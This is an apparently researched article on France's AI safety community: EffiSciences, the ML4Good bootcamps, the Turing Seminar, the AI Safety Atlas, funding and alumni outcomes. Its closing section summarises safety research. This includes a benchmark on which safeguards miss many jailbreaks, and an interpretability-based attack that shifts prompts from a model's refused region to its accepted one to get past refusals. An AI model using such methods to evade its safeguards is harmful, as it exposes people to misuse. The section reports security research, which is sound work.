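# EffiSciences, ML4Good, Pause IA and alignment researchers: the AI safety community in France

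## EffiSciences from 2022 to 2026

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. The French groups that took it up after 2022 worry mostly about catastrophes, such as a very capable system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developers' control. Alignment researchers do technical work to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. AI governance covers the laws, standards, treaties and company rules on how people build and use AI.

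When the French groups started, very few people anywhere worked on AI safety for a living. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an introduction to the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that around 300 people worked directly on AI-related existential risk (the risk that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects), about two-thirds of them in technical research. Spending on reducing the worst risks came to about $50 million in 2020, compared with billions on making AI more capable. In a field this small, someone who brings in ten colleagues may well do more good than someone who writes another paper. This is the case for field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people to work on a problem.

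The obvious place to do this in France is the grandes écoles, selective institutions that admit students mainly by competitive examination and train a large share of the country's leading researchers, engineers and senior officials. Several of them, each called an École normale supérieure (ENS), specialise in training researchers. ENS Ulm, in Paris, is especially strong in mathematics and computer science. ENS Paris-Saclay, south of the city, hosts the MVA, a master's programme in mathematics and machine learning. The MVA attracts most of the best French AI students, according to CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which grew out of EffiSciences in 2024. Nathalie Carrasco, the head of ENS Paris-Saclay, argued in News Tank's *Les ENS ont la responsabilité d'éclairer les décideurs* (2023) that the ENS have a duty to inform decision-makers as well as to train excellent scientists. A course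 at two or three of these schools can therefore reach many of the people who will later do AI research in France or advise its ministers.

### The founding and the plan

A small group of students and researchers founded EffiSciences, a non-profit association, in January 2022. One co-founder, Jérémy Andréoletti, a doctoral student in computational biology at ENS in Paris, also helped start an effective altruism group there. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and EffiSciences' publications show a similar interest in quantifying results.

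The association wanted to turn scientific research towards the most pressing problems of the century, and it picked three: AI safety, biological risks and climate change. By mid-2023 it had about 20 volunteers and 4 employees across all three. That June, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, writing for the AI team, published *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* (2023) on the forum LessWrong. It is a frank account of what the team had tried, including its failures, but it was written by the people who ran the programmes, and the first-year figures come from them.

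The team called its plan ExTRA, after its four steps of exposure, technical upskilling, research and alignment. In the exposure step, students hear at a talk, hackathon or one-day course that advanced AI could be dangerous and that they could do something about it. Those who stay interested then learn enough machine learning and enough of the safety literature to be useful. The team taught this mainly through ML4Good, a residential bootcamp that it judged its best programme. Research comes next, normally through an internship and then a doctorate or a job in a laboratory. The last step, alignment, is presumably the goal of the other three, and Dana and colleagues explained it least. In 2023 they worked almost entirely on the first two steps. They had one research intern and wanted more, and they planned to leave the end of the process, especially promoting concrete governance measures, to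 other organisations.

The second argument was about academic acceptance. Unlike AI safety, AI ethics was already respectable in French universities, so professors could teach it and find funding for it without much trouble. If the most scientifically solid parts of AI safety became equally accepted, students would no longer have to choose between an academic career and work on AI risk. This is why the team put so much effort into the Turing Seminar, its accredited course at the two ENS and the MVA, even though the course converted few students.

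Many of the students whom EffiSciences trained could not move on to research because they could not find a first internship. They looked in France, where almost nobody offered one in AI safety, and places on foreign programmes such as SERI MATS, a mentored research scheme in California, were scarce. With so few openings, Dana and colleagues advised other organisers to "optimize for a very small number of people" who were exceptionally bright or exceptionally motivated. They also planned to create openings themselves, through internships at EffiSciences and possibly a research laboratory in Paris.

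### Hackathons, talks and study groups

Besides the bootcamps and the university course, the AI team ran five kinds of activity in its first year or so. The results and verdicts here are those Dana and colleagues gave in June 2023.

| Activity | Scale | Result | EffiSciences' verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Educational hackathons | 2 events, about 150 students | 3 people highly involved | Too much time and money (about €12,000) |
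| Apart Research hackathons | 4 events | 3 prizes, no finished publication | Excellent and very cheap |
| Training days | 3 days, 45 students | A filter for bootcamp applicants | Efficient and cheap |
| Talks | 250 students | About 10 still in contact | Not very successful with students |
| Lovelace study groups | 4 groups of 5 | Remote groups soon stopped meeting | Did not work well |

The educational hackathons came early and were the most ambitious. EffiSciences ran the first in October 2022 with 42 AI, a student association at the Paris programming school 42. It covered robustness under distribution shift, or how to build a model that still works when the data differ from its training data. The well-known alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Stuart Armstrong gave talks. The second hackathon took place remotely through the Collège de France, lasted two months and doubled as an assignment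 for an AI course. The cost was about €4,000 for each of three highly involved people, not counting volunteers' time.

Besides the money, the organisers were disappointed that participants spent their time writing code in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, instead of thinking hard about the dangers of AI. They wrote that next time they would hold a "thinkathon". They also credited the events with making EffiSciences known to French institutions, which is plausible for events of that size but hard to check.

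Hosting hackathons organised by others turned out to be much better value. Apart Research, which runs short research competitions in AI safety, supplied the subjects and paid for the food, so EffiSciences only had to book a room. EffiSciences teams took first and fourth place in a round on interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally) and second place in one on governance. The weekends suited students who already knew the field and wanted to try research for two days, but they did little to recruit newcomers. By June 2023, none of the teams had published work based on its entry.

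The team came to prefer the training day for newcomers. It condensed the Turing Seminar into one day of talks and exercises, leaving out most of the technical detail. Each training day cost about €100 in food, and the teachers also had to prepare. The organisers saw the format as a cheap way to find good candidates for the bootcamps and intended to hold it regularly, but they had run it only three times and so had little evidence for this view.

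Plain talks were the least effective format per attendee, with about 4% of the students who came still in touch afterwards. Dana and colleagues attributed this to the lack of quick feedback between speaker and listener, and concluded that drawing someone in takes one-to-one contact. But talks for established researchers by Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, and David Dalrymple, a researcher known as Davidad, drew senior academics, and some collaborations followed.

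The Lovelace groups failed despite starting with suitable students. In November 2022 EffiSciences put 20 students, most of them bootcamp graduates, into four groups that would meet every week, work on AI safety projects and hold one another to account. The format was meant to reduce the need for mentors, who were in short supply. Groups that met online had trouble fixing a time and soon gave up. Some students, left to themselves, ran out of time or motivation. All of them could ask for help, but in practice they did not. The organisers recommended that any future groups have set reading each week, a weekly meeting, and a mentor at least every three weeks. Meanwhile, the organisers' own Friday gatherings at ENS Ulm, held in person with a talk each time, had grown from a couple of people to about 15.

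Twenty students is a small sample to generalise from. Still, the talks and the Lovelace groups failed in a similar way, with nobody close by to notice when a student disengaged. The formats the team rated highly all put students and organisers in one room for at least a day.

### Counting careers

EffiSciences compared these different activities using a single measure, the "counterfactual full-time equivalent", which is the team's estimate of how much full-time work on AI safety people would do in the coming months because of a given activity. A student who would otherwise have gone into finance and now spends half the week on AI safety counts as 0.5, while one who would have done the same work anyway counts as zero. The two French bootcamps scored 7.4 in total, or 3.7 per camp.

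Across the whole unit, Dana and colleagues counted 43 highly engaged people, whose work added up to 23 full-time equivalents. Neither figure is directly comparable to the worldwide field of around 300, who all worked directly on the problem, because the 43 included students, people writing blog posts or helping to teach a course, and others with internships or policy jobs. The figure of 23 was also partly a forecast, because it included months still to come.

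The 43 also included some of the organisers. The team listed founding the AI unit as a separate activity and credited it with the safety work that founders and volunteers would not otherwise have done. This is defensible, since they did spend time on that work, but it makes the total a poor guide to how many outsiders EffiSciences had won over. In the same post, the team wrote that 30 of the 700 students they had reached were turning their careers towards AI safety research or field-building. The other 13 may well be founders and volunteers, though the team did not say so.

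It is harder to establish what EffiSciences caused, because that requires knowing what the same people would have done without it. The usual method is to follow a comparison group, such as applicants who just missed a place, but EffiSciences had none. The people who judged the effect had also run the programmes, and they ended their post with an appeal for funds. Their advice to recruit exceptionally bright and motivated people makes the effect even harder to judge, because such people might have found AI safety on their own, particularly in the year when ChatGPT appeared and the French press began to write regularly about AI.

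EffiSciences was probably not just trying to impress donors, since it published the Lovelace story and discounted 43 people to 23. Counting its help to groups abroad, including one in Lausanne that ran its own bootcamp, would have raised the score, but the team left it out. The ranking of activities is probably more reliable than the total, because the same people with the same leanings scored all of them. The figure of 23 is best read as an informed guess, made in June 2023, about a few dozen people at the start of their careers. It doesn't show how many of them still work on AI safety in 2026.

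### CeSIA, ML4Good and the biorisks unit

EffiSciences' AI work soon outgrew the organisation, and in March 2024 CeSIA (Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA) started as a separate organisation in Paris. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, until then head of AI at EffiSciences, became its executive director. Dana and Andréoletti collaborated with it, and Siméon Campos, another co-founder of EffiSciences, became an adviser. CeSIA took over the bootcamps and the university courses. Its staff describe the bootcamps as the beginning of their own work, so both EffiSciences and CeSIA now claim the same early results. By late 2024 CeSIA had 8 employees. It advised the French government and contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the sort of governance work EffiSciences had once meant to leave to others.

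ML4Good then also split off. CeSIA announced a dedicated organisation for the bootcamps, led by Nia Gardner, who had helped set up the German camp in 2023. In the summer of 2026, ML4Good advertised in its own name on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* for someone to teach technical AI safety to legal professionals, with a deadline of 12 July.

EffiSciences itself continued its other work, chiefly in biology. From 17 September to 17 December 2024 it ran a seminar on biological risks at ENS Ulm, open to students of every department and worth three credits. The programme, *Séminaire Biorisques*, lists lectures on antibiotic resistance, emerging diseases, pandemic response, laboratory accidents and bioterrorism. Tristan Ruffiot, a doctoral student at the Institut Pasteur, taught the seminar. Each student had to design a project against a biological risk and defend it before the class,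 and the teachers marked it on feasibility and likely impact. The AI team had used a similar method, teaching an accredited course at an elite school with students' next steps in mind. Andréoletti and others also worked on a report and an accompanying seminar about how to organise French research around public goals.

EffiSciences also returned to the bootcamp format. In late 2024 or 2025, it sought funding on the platform Manifund for a five-day biosecurity camp modelled on ML4Good, with two virologists, Erwan Sallard and Sriram Kumar, in charge of the teaching. An application for European money had failed. The association had put up €5,000 of its own, enough for lodging, insurance and food, and asked for another €1,000 to €5,000 to help with travel and pay the cooks, organisers and teachers something. Austin Chen of Manifund approved the grant, citing the association's record in AI safety,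 though it had by then handed on its work in that field. The appeal is the latest evidence of EffiSciences' own activity. It is unclear whether the camp went ahead or what the association has done in 2026.

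## How the ML4Good bootcamps grew, 2022–2026

The bootcamp began in 2022 as Machine Learning for Good, soon shortened to ML4Good. Each camp took 16 to 20 trainees and two teachers to a rented house in the countryside for ten days. EffiSciences later imitated the bootcamp in its plans for biosecurity.

### The original ten-day camp

At first the trainees did about seven hours of technical work a day. They started with basic PyTorch and worked up to building a transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, from scratch. They then learned the basics of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) and interpretability. In the evenings the teachers summarised AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course for newcomers, and visiting machine-learning researchers presented their work. Towards the end, trainees spent more time reading and working on small projects.

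EffiSciences based the technical part on MLAB, a three-week bootcamp at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in California. Cutting the course to ten days helped make it much cheaper. Dana and colleagues also favoured a shorter course because they thought the camp did most of its good by getting people started, and less by teaching them machine learning. They wanted trainees to leave believing they could do meaningful work within two years, and thought study groups and hackathons could cover the rest of the teaching afterwards.

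That plan depends on what happens after the camp, and follow-up has been weak. The Lovelace study groups, filled mostly with bootcamp graduates, did not last long. Carolina Oliveira, then one of ML4Good's two full-time employees, told Gergő Gaspar in a 2025 interview that there was still "not a lot of follow-up" apart from occasional meetups and updates. The organisers now do more of this work during the camp, through career planning and one-to-one conversations. At the Singapore camp of September 2025, many participants used their final project to set up ways to hold one another to their plans, according to one participant's *Experience report ML4Good bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*. It is unclear whether these arrangements lasted any longer than the Lovelace groups.

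By June 2023 EffiSciences had run two camps in France for 36 people, and it counted 16 of them as highly involved in AI safety. It credited the camps with 7.4 counterfactual full-time equivalents, or a little under half a full-time job for each of the 16. A success rate of 44% is high for a ten-day course, even if "highly involved" could include people who were still studying. The first trainees may also have been easier to win over than later ones. Oliveira, who was not there and was partly guessing, thought they were mostly master's and doctoral students at the founder's university.

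### Expansion abroad

The Lausanne AI Alignment group grew out of the first camp and held its own ML4Good camp in February 2023. EffiSciences helped with that camp and then with one in Germany, which Yannick Mühlhäuser, Evander Hammer and Nia Gardner organised. It offered other groups teachers, programming exercises and logistical advice, and it opened its next camp to applicants from abroad.

ML4Good reported in 2025 that camps followed in Britain, Brazil, Colombia and Italy. When CeSIA announced its creation, it said others had replicated the camps a dozen times worldwide. Oliveira expected another 12 in 2025. The camp in Singapore that September was probably the first in Asia. Its 14 participants, fewer than usual, came from Southeast Asia, China, Taiwan and Japan.

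Before ML4Good became a full-time organisation, people organised each camp separately. Oliveira told Gaspar that the lack of standard procedures had probably made each camp more expensive. The new organisation had only two full-time staff, Oliveira and Gardner, and everyone else worked on contract. Sometimes several camps ran at once, which Oliveira found very difficult to organise. ML4Good also kept its ties to the people who had started it. The Singapore course followed CeSIA's textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*, and Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who wrote the original curriculum, was due to teach at the first governance camp.

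That camp was scheduled for 17 to 27 July 2025 in France and required no technical knowledge. EffiSciences had wanted governance versions of its activities since 2023. About 40% of the new curriculum came from the technical course, so that people heading for policy work would understand the systems they hoped to regulate. The rest was to cover the main approaches to AI governance and the history of the European Union's AI Act, and to include workshops on explaining the risks to lawmakers and the public. Oliveira hoped to attract people from think tanks and government, as well as "super-connectors" who know many others in the field.

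In 2026 all the camps lasted eight days, as some already had by 2025. ML4Good offered two tracks, one technical and one for governance and strategy. It scheduled six camps for the spring. ML4Good (2026) then announced four more for September and October, with another planned in East Asia.

| Dates in 2026 | Place | Track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11–19 April | Western Europe | Technical |
| 17–25 April | South Africa | Technical |
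| 17–25 April | South Africa | Governance and strategy |
| 4–12 May | Europe | Governance and strategy |
| 6–14 May | Central Europe | Technical |
| 1–9 June | Canada | Technical |
| 2–10 September | United Kingdom | Technical |
| 14–22 September | France | Governance and strategy |
| 26 September–4 October | France | Technical |
| 19–27 October | France | Governance and strategy |

The ten camps had about 20 places each, enough for around 200 people in total. Four of the ten were on governance, a year after the first governance camp. Three of the four autumn camps were in France.

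### What participants reported

The camps are exhausting. In Blackpool, in March and April 2024, the programme ran from nine in the morning until nine at night on most days. *Experience report ML4Good AI safety bootcamp* describes a lecture on a subject such as transformers, then programming exercises, a discussion workshop and an afternoon of group work, with presentations after dinner. The late sessions were often unproductive, and the report recommends keeping a day or two free afterwards to recover. The organisers seem to have noticed the problem, because when the camp returned to Blackpool in September, they ended the day's sessions at 7.30 pm, before dinner. The Singapore camp also finished at that time.

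By 2024 the camps had also become less technical. *Reflections on ML4Good*, by a participant who attended in Germany that year, reports that about half the time went on other subjects, such as forecasting when very capable AI might arrive. The participant wanted more technical content and fewer feedback forms. In *ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp Experience Report*, a software engineer who attended the September camp in Blackpool suspected that some technical sessions had been too hard for some of the group, and suggested parallel lectures at two levels and some check that people had done the preparatory work. Participants ranged from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, which made it hard to teach them as one class, and the teachers coped partly by improvising. They encouraged the participant who wrote the March report, and who already knew much of the material, to spend the sessions writing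 critiques of papers.

None of these participants thought the camp had made them researchers. *Reflections on ML4Good* says that after ten days a newcomer would not be "even remotely competent" in technical AI safety. The software engineer warned that anyone already set on interpretability would spend 95% of the camp on other things. The participants valued the overview of the field, new friends and time to think about their careers. The participant who wrote the March report had assumed that a technical background was useless in governance, but changed their mind during the camp.

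All four recommended the camp, as one would expect from people who chose to write about it. The software engineer's report even came out of a writing group that participants had formed to make sure they did something after the camp. The reports are good evidence of how participants spent their days and what annoyed them, but not of how the typical participant fared a year later.

### Who gets in

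A typical application round in 2025 drew 130 to 150 applicants. The organisers interviewed about 40 and accepted about 20, or roughly one applicant in seven.

ML4Good used to rely on the written form alone, but now also holds interviews. Oliveira told Gaspar that language models had made the forms much harder to judge, since an applicant could now generate a convincing account of a motivation they did not have. The interview takes about 15 minutes and has three or four questions, mostly about why the person wants to work on AI safety and what they plan to do next. These answers matter more than technical background. A determined applicant can presumably rehearse for such a short interview, but it is harder to fake than an essay. For the summer 2026 round, ML4Good told applicants that it would reject anything written by AI and that bullet points were fine. It also asked them to choose a camp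 in their own part of the world, to reduce travel and build regional communities.

ML4Good has also changed whom it looks for. Most participants at the September 2024 camp in Blackpool were finishing a degree or had just finished one. Since then the organisation has put more effort into recruiting people with jobs, and in its spring 2026 announcement it was "especially excited" about professionals who could soon contribute directly. Oliveira said the board had come to expect very capable AI sooner and did not want recruits to pass through several fellowships before they started work. People with work experience were also easier to place, because many of the jobs that needed filling were outside universities.

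This makes sense if time is short, but it may reduce how much difference each bootcamp place makes. The summer 2026 announcement asked for people who had already taken a first step, such as completing a course, attending a local group or reading extensively. Such a person with ten years' experience in policy or engineering is more useful on the first day than a student who has never heard of alignment, but is also more likely to have found a way into the field without ML4Good. Oliveira did want to reach motivated people outside the existing circle, but called marketing a "huge pain point" because the team had not worked out where to find them or what to say to them.

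### What the camps cost

The first camps cost about €900 per participant, or €32,400 for 36 people. That is roughly €2,000 for each of the 16 who became highly involved and €4,400 for each counterfactual full-time equivalent. EffiSciences' educational hackathons had cost about twice as much per highly involved person.

By 2025 the average camp cost €30,000, or €1,500 per person for 20 people, so twelve camps a year would cost about €360,000. One eight-day camp for 20 people cost €22,000, while another cost about €40,000 because the organisers had planned for 30 participants, of whom 26 came. The largest expense was pay for teachers, assistants and cooks, followed by the venue.

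The rise from €900 to €1,500 a head seems to contradict Oliveira's belief that the early camps were more expensive. EffiSciences relied heavily on volunteers, which probably explains much of the difference. Oliveira may also have been thinking of the separately organised camps of 2024. According to *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024*, written by a participant, the German camp that year received a grant of €53,000 and had 25 participants, five teaching assistants, three organisers and a cook. If it spent the whole grant, it cost about €2,100 per participant.

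If the later camps worked as well per participant as the first two, then at €1,500 per participant they would cost about €3,400 for each highly involved person and €7,300 for each counterfactual full-time equivalent. If they worked only a quarter as well, the second figure would rise to about €29,000. That would still be cheap if the person stayed in the field for a decade, but poor value if they gave up after six months. EffiSciences estimated outcomes only a few months ahead, so we can't tell from its figures which case is closer to the truth.

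These sums also leave out some expenses and the participants' time. Participants generally pay for their own travel, though some receive up to €180 towards it. They give up eight to ten days and do 10 to 20 hours of preparation beforehand, which is harder for a working engineer than for a student in the holidays. It is unclear whether the €30,000 includes a share of the two permanent salaries. The €900 almost certainly leaves out most of what it cost to run EffiSciences. According to Longterm Wiki's *EffiSciences*, the association received $205,000 in July 2023 for its work with students on AI, biological risks and climate change. That money came too late for the first two camps and paid for much else, but it gives an idea of the size of the organisation behind them.

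### Who pays

Most of the money that can be traced came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. At first it paid for camps country by country. It gave €53,000 for the German camp (Open Philanthropy, *Effective Altruism Germany*, 2024), in a grant dated May 2024 (Good Ventures, *Effective Altruism Germany*, 2024). It also gave the organisation Dandelion Labs £82,300 for two camps in Britain, about £41,000 each.

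From 2025 the money went to ML4Good itself. It received £114,504 in January, then worth about $140,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025). Good Ventures lists a later grant of £709,496, or about $955,000, over two years.

ML4Good can be credited with about $1.1 million from the two grants together, because the larger grant is unlikely to include the smaller one. The funder describes the larger grant as following the January support, and the two dollar figures use different exchange rates, so the funder converted them at different times. The two grants also add up to exactly £824,000, a round total which suggests that the funder agreed on one overall sum and subtracted what it had already paid.

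The two-year grant provides about £355,000 a year, or a little over €400,000 at 2025 exchange rates. Twelve camps at the average cost would leave perhaps €50,000 of that for the permanent staff and everything else. ML4Good would then need to run fewer camps or find another source of income. The European Commission may be one, since Ségerie calls ML4Good an "EU Commission-funded programme" in *CV Segerie 2026*, though it is unclear how much the Commission pays. Apart from any Commission funding, the camps depend heavily on a single donor.

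### What became of the participants

ML4Good's evidence of success is mostly a list of former participants' employers. In its spring 2026 announcement, ML4Good said that former participants had gone on to roles at the UK AI Safety Institute, the European Commission, the research programme MATS, CeSIA, SaferAI and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In the summer, ML4Good replaced the Berkeley centre on this list with the Future of Life Institute, an American campaigning organisation.

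These are among the places where someone who wanted to reduce the risks from AI would hope to work. But ML4Good did not say how many people had gone to each, when they went or what they did there. If it had run about two dozen camps by the end of 2025, as the figures from CeSIA and Oliveira suggest, it probably had more than 400 alumni, and a handful of good placements would be unsurprising in a group that size. MATS is a training programme, so some of the "roles" may be further training. CeSIA does employ people, but it comes from the same circle as the camps and would naturally recruit from them.

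ML4Good should have much more data on outcomes, because applicants have to agree to fill in surveys after the camp, but it does not seem to have published the results. The only count of outcomes is still from June 2023 and covers 36 people at two camps that were longer and more technical than later ones and aimed at a different audience.

As with EffiSciences' early figures, even a full count of jobs would probably include people who would have found such jobs anyway, since ML4Good chooses participants largely for their determination to work on AI safety. Some participants do credit the camp with a change of direction. The participant who wrote the Singapore report had been unsure whether to enter the field and said the camp was enough of a nudge to spend more time on it. This is believable, but they wrote soon after the camp, when enthusiasm tends to be high.

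The interviews now provide the comparison group that EffiSciences lacked. In each round, about 20 applicants reach the interview stage but do not get a place. ML4Good could ask them, a year or two later, the same questions it asks its alumni. The accepted group would still be somewhat stronger, since the interviewers chose them, but drawing lots for the last few places would correct for this. Twelve camps a year would provide around 240 people to compare with that year's participants, and surveying them would cost far less than running a single camp.

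## University courses, student groups and alignment researchers, 2022–2026

EffiSciences aimed its university course, the Turing Seminar, at elite-school students who needed credits and may never have thought about catastrophic risk, whereas most people who apply to a bootcamp already care about AI safety.

### The Turing Seminar

Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie began teaching the seminar in 2022, and by June 2023 he and his colleagues had run it at ENS Ulm, at ENS Paris-Saclay and in the MVA. It had ten two-hour sessions and about a thousand slides. Ségerie took the outline from AGI Safety Fundamentals, the reading course the bootcamps also used. The seminar started with what the best AI systems of the day could do, then covered threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how AI could cause serious harm. The last part covered interpretability in image-recognition networks and transformers.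 Dana and colleagues advised anyone copying the course to keep it interactive, with exercises after each part of a lesson and ten-minute student discussions.

Forty students took the three courses in the first year. Five of them wanted to learn more afterwards, and two were going to teach the course the following year. The bootcamps had done far better, but their organisers had selected participants for motivation.

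Dana and colleagues blamed the weak result partly on the lack of safety internships in France, which left even students convinced by the lectures without an obvious next step. The team still wanted to continue, and thought the course had shown that topics such as interpretability were mature enough to teach at a top university. The course also gave them a working relationship with the schools, and some professors agreed to set a final exam on AI safety in their own courses. Exposing future AI researchers to the arguments may also matter even if they never work on safety, though that benefit is almost impossible to measure.

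The credibility argument has held up fairly well. Enrolment had risen to 100 master's students a year by the time the teachers sought money on Manifund to turn the course into a textbook. Ségerie's 2026 CV still lists him as head teacher at both ENS Ulm and the MVA. He has also assessed students' safety projects in the MVA's course on responsible machine learning. But he is still the director of an outside organisation, and it would be better evidence of academic acceptance if permanent professors had taken over the seminar.

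In 2024, CeSIA described the seminar as the only accredited course in France on the safety of general-purpose AI and suggested, with a question mark, that it was the first in continental Europe. By 2026, Ségerie was calling it the first in the European Union.

### From slides to a textbook

The textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*, was a response to a problem with the reading courses the seminar drew on. Their syllabuses linked to blog posts and papers that each assumed knowledge newcomers lacked, and these readings often used different names for the same idea. Markov Grey, who became the textbook's main author, had seen the effect both as a participant and as a discussion leader. About half of a typical reading group dropped out by the fourth week, and only two or three of the ten or twelve members still came regularly at the end.

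Grey began writing one-page summaries of the readings in 2022. Grey, Ségerie and Jeanne Salle, who taught the seminar at ENS Ulm, then worked without funding for seven or eight months on a single continuous text. They planned a one-page summary for each chapter and a paragraph for each section, so that readers could choose how much detail to read. They also covered more than the first seminar had, with chapters on evaluating AI models, supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors, and governance. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) names Open Philanthropy as the funder, and an individual grant-maker, Ryan Kidd, also gave money through Manifund.

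By early 2025 the book had nine chapters and more than 600 pages, and only one person worked on it full-time. The team asked for €47,000 to continue for six months, or up to €183,000 for a year with five translations. In their appeal on Manifund, they said that over 400 students had used the book in six months and that it had spread mostly without marketing. But roughly three-quarters of the readers came through courses that the authors or their close colleagues ran. ML4Good accounted for 250 students a year and the two ENS for about 100. The book did spread without marketing to the University of British Columbia, where 30 to 50 students used it and the organisers chose it again for the next round, and to AI Safety Collab, an online programme with about 80 students.

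The outside share has probably grown since. CeSIA's *Impact* reports more than 1,000 students in total, including over 300 from AI Safety Collab in the second quarter of 2025. Readers gave the newer chapters an average of 4.2 out of 5 and the older ones 3.7. These ratings show that students like the book, but they don't measure how much students learn from it.

### Student groups

EffiSciences' Friday gatherings at ENS Ulm, which the organisers called the "Frid'AIs", started in spring 2023 and grew quickly. After each talk, the students discussed it and then worked side by side. Salle also organised a weekly reading group. By late 2024, CeSIA was holding about one small event a week, at ENS Ulm or online.

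Larger meetings took place off campus. CeSIA's *AI Safety meetup* drew 74 people in June 2024 at Station F, a large start-up centre in Paris. Thomas Winninger, then a second-year student at Télécom SudParis, an engineering school near Paris, spoke there about model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model or its training data. In April 2025 he gave another talk, with CeSIA at École polytechnique, on using interpretability to attack and defend language models. Ségerie has also supervised student projects at that school. The talk and projects there suggest interest at the engineering schools, but they do not amount to a lasting student group.

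By 2026 more of the community's visible activity took place in the city than in the schools. On 12 February Ségerie spoke about the race towards superintelligence at Sony's Paris research laboratory, as part of a seminar series (ai-phi, *Are We Losing Control?*, 2026). Another event, an informal evening at a bar, drew 21 people (Luma, *Afterwork AI safety Paris*). The host wrote that it had "been a while" since the last gathering and wanted to expand a shared workspace for people in the field. This suggests a community of people who already work on AI safety or are trying to, whereas the original idea was for students to meet every Friday at ENS.

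### The shortage of research places

Dana and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the existing routes into research were "clogged". EffiSciences tried to make up for the lack of internships with volunteer supervisors. It sought mentors who would meet groups of one to three students for an hour or two a week over about three months, and encouraged people to apply even if they doubted their skills. The team had also considered a research laboratory in Paris, which does not seem to have opened.

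Students with the same interests now have more options if they are willing to call the subject something else. Winninger spent the second half of 2024 at Thales, the defence and electronics company, reproducing and improving attacks on language models, then did an internship in 2025 on explaining language models at Inria, the national computer science institute. Dentan, who graduated from the MVA in 2023, went on to a doctorate at École polytechnique on how language models memorise their training data and how attackers can extract it. Chataigner, an engineering graduate of CentraleSupélec, is doing a joint doctorate at Paris-Saclay and McGill on more reliable ways to evaluate language models. There are industry jobs too. Mistral AI, the French model developer, advertised on Welcome to the Jungle for a safety scientist to investigate misuse and train models to behave more safely.

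Most of these places are in security, privacy or evaluation, and France offers less choice to someone who wants to study how a model could come to pursue the wrong goals. The best academic option is probably LIP6, a computer science laboratory at Sorbonne University, where Vincent Corruble advises the *Atlas* and organised an AI safety symposium with LIP6 and CeSIA. A postdoctoral researcher in Corruble's team works on ways to check claims about large training runs without exposing confidential details. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) pays for that post, so even here the French state has not created a permanent job. Salle, who had taught the subject at ENS Ulm, moved to Germany and is now a doctoral student in the *AI Safety and Alignment* group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen.

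### Where the first organisers went

The 2023 post listed three authors and five people who helped them. The best-known of these eight are a small and unrepresentative sample, but their careers show the kind of work people in this circle found or created.

Léo Dana, the lead author, is the one who became an academic researcher in France. Dana is doing a doctorate on the mathematics of how neural networks learn, at Inria in Paris under Loucas Pillaud-Vivien and Francis Bach. The topic reflects an interest in what trained models compute, which is also the central question of interpretability. Dana volunteered to help teach the Turing Seminar and the bootcamps, but now describes this in the past tense.

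Ségerie, who wrote the post with Dana and Florent Berthet, has moved towards policy. He leads CeSIA's team of seven and was due to serve from 2026 to 2028 as one of the official evaluators for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, working on manipulation. He still publishes, but many of his recent papers are reviews of the field or are about international cooperation.

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk. He was its chief executive in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025), a biography for a Singapore conference. The OECD's *Siméon Campos* now lists him as founder and board member, so he presumably no longer runs it day to day. He also works on technical standards for AI.

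Tom David wrote about AI for the think tank Institut Montaigne and, according to his Manifund appeal, co-founded PRISM Eval, a company that tests the safety of AI models. He is now chief executive of the GPAI Policy Lab, which he also co-founded. According to Oxford AIGI's *Tom David*, the lab studies how people might lose control of advanced AI and how countries could verify one another's commitments. makesense's *General-Purpose AI Policy Lab* lists the lab's address in Puteaux, on the edge of Paris.

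EffiSciences set out to produce researchers, but several of its leaders went on to found organisations. Temperament may partly explain this, since people who start a student association are more likely than most to start something else. But the shortage of research posts surely played a role too, because it is easier to found a small non-profit with foreign money than to create a professorship.

### Three papers from 2025

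CeSIA's main technical project tests safeguards, the separate programs that watch a conversation with an AI model and try to block misuse. In 2024 its researchers published a benchmark called BELLS, on which every safeguard they tested detected fewer than 34.2% of the jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) in at least one set. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), by Mariaccia, Ségerie and Diego Dorn, compared specialised safeguards with general-purpose language models that were asked whether a request was harmful, and found that the general models did better. The title refers to a well-known pattern in AI research, where general methods with more computing power tend to overtake methods designed for one task.

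If this holds, a company that buys a dedicated filter may get less protection than it would from a good general model, although the general model usually costs more to run. But when more capable models score higher on a safety test, the test may partly measure capability, and a developer could present ordinary gains in capability as safety work. Mariaccia and colleagues discussed this objection and replied that they were exposing unsolved problems in current safeguards. The models they tested are now old, so the rankings matter less than the method.

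In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, Winninger, Addad and Kapusta used interpretability to get models to answer prompts they would normally refuse. A language model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. Prompts that the model refuses tend to lie in a different region from those it accepts. Older automated attacks mostly searched for words that produced a harmful answer, without using what was known about the refusal mechanism. The three researchers first located the two regions, then searched for changes to the prompt that moved it from the refused region to the accepted one. The attack succeeded 80 to 95% of the time on several small open models, often within minutes. It requires access to the model's internals, so it mainly concerns models that anyone can download. Interpretability,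 which the Turing Seminar taught as a safety technique, can also help attackers.

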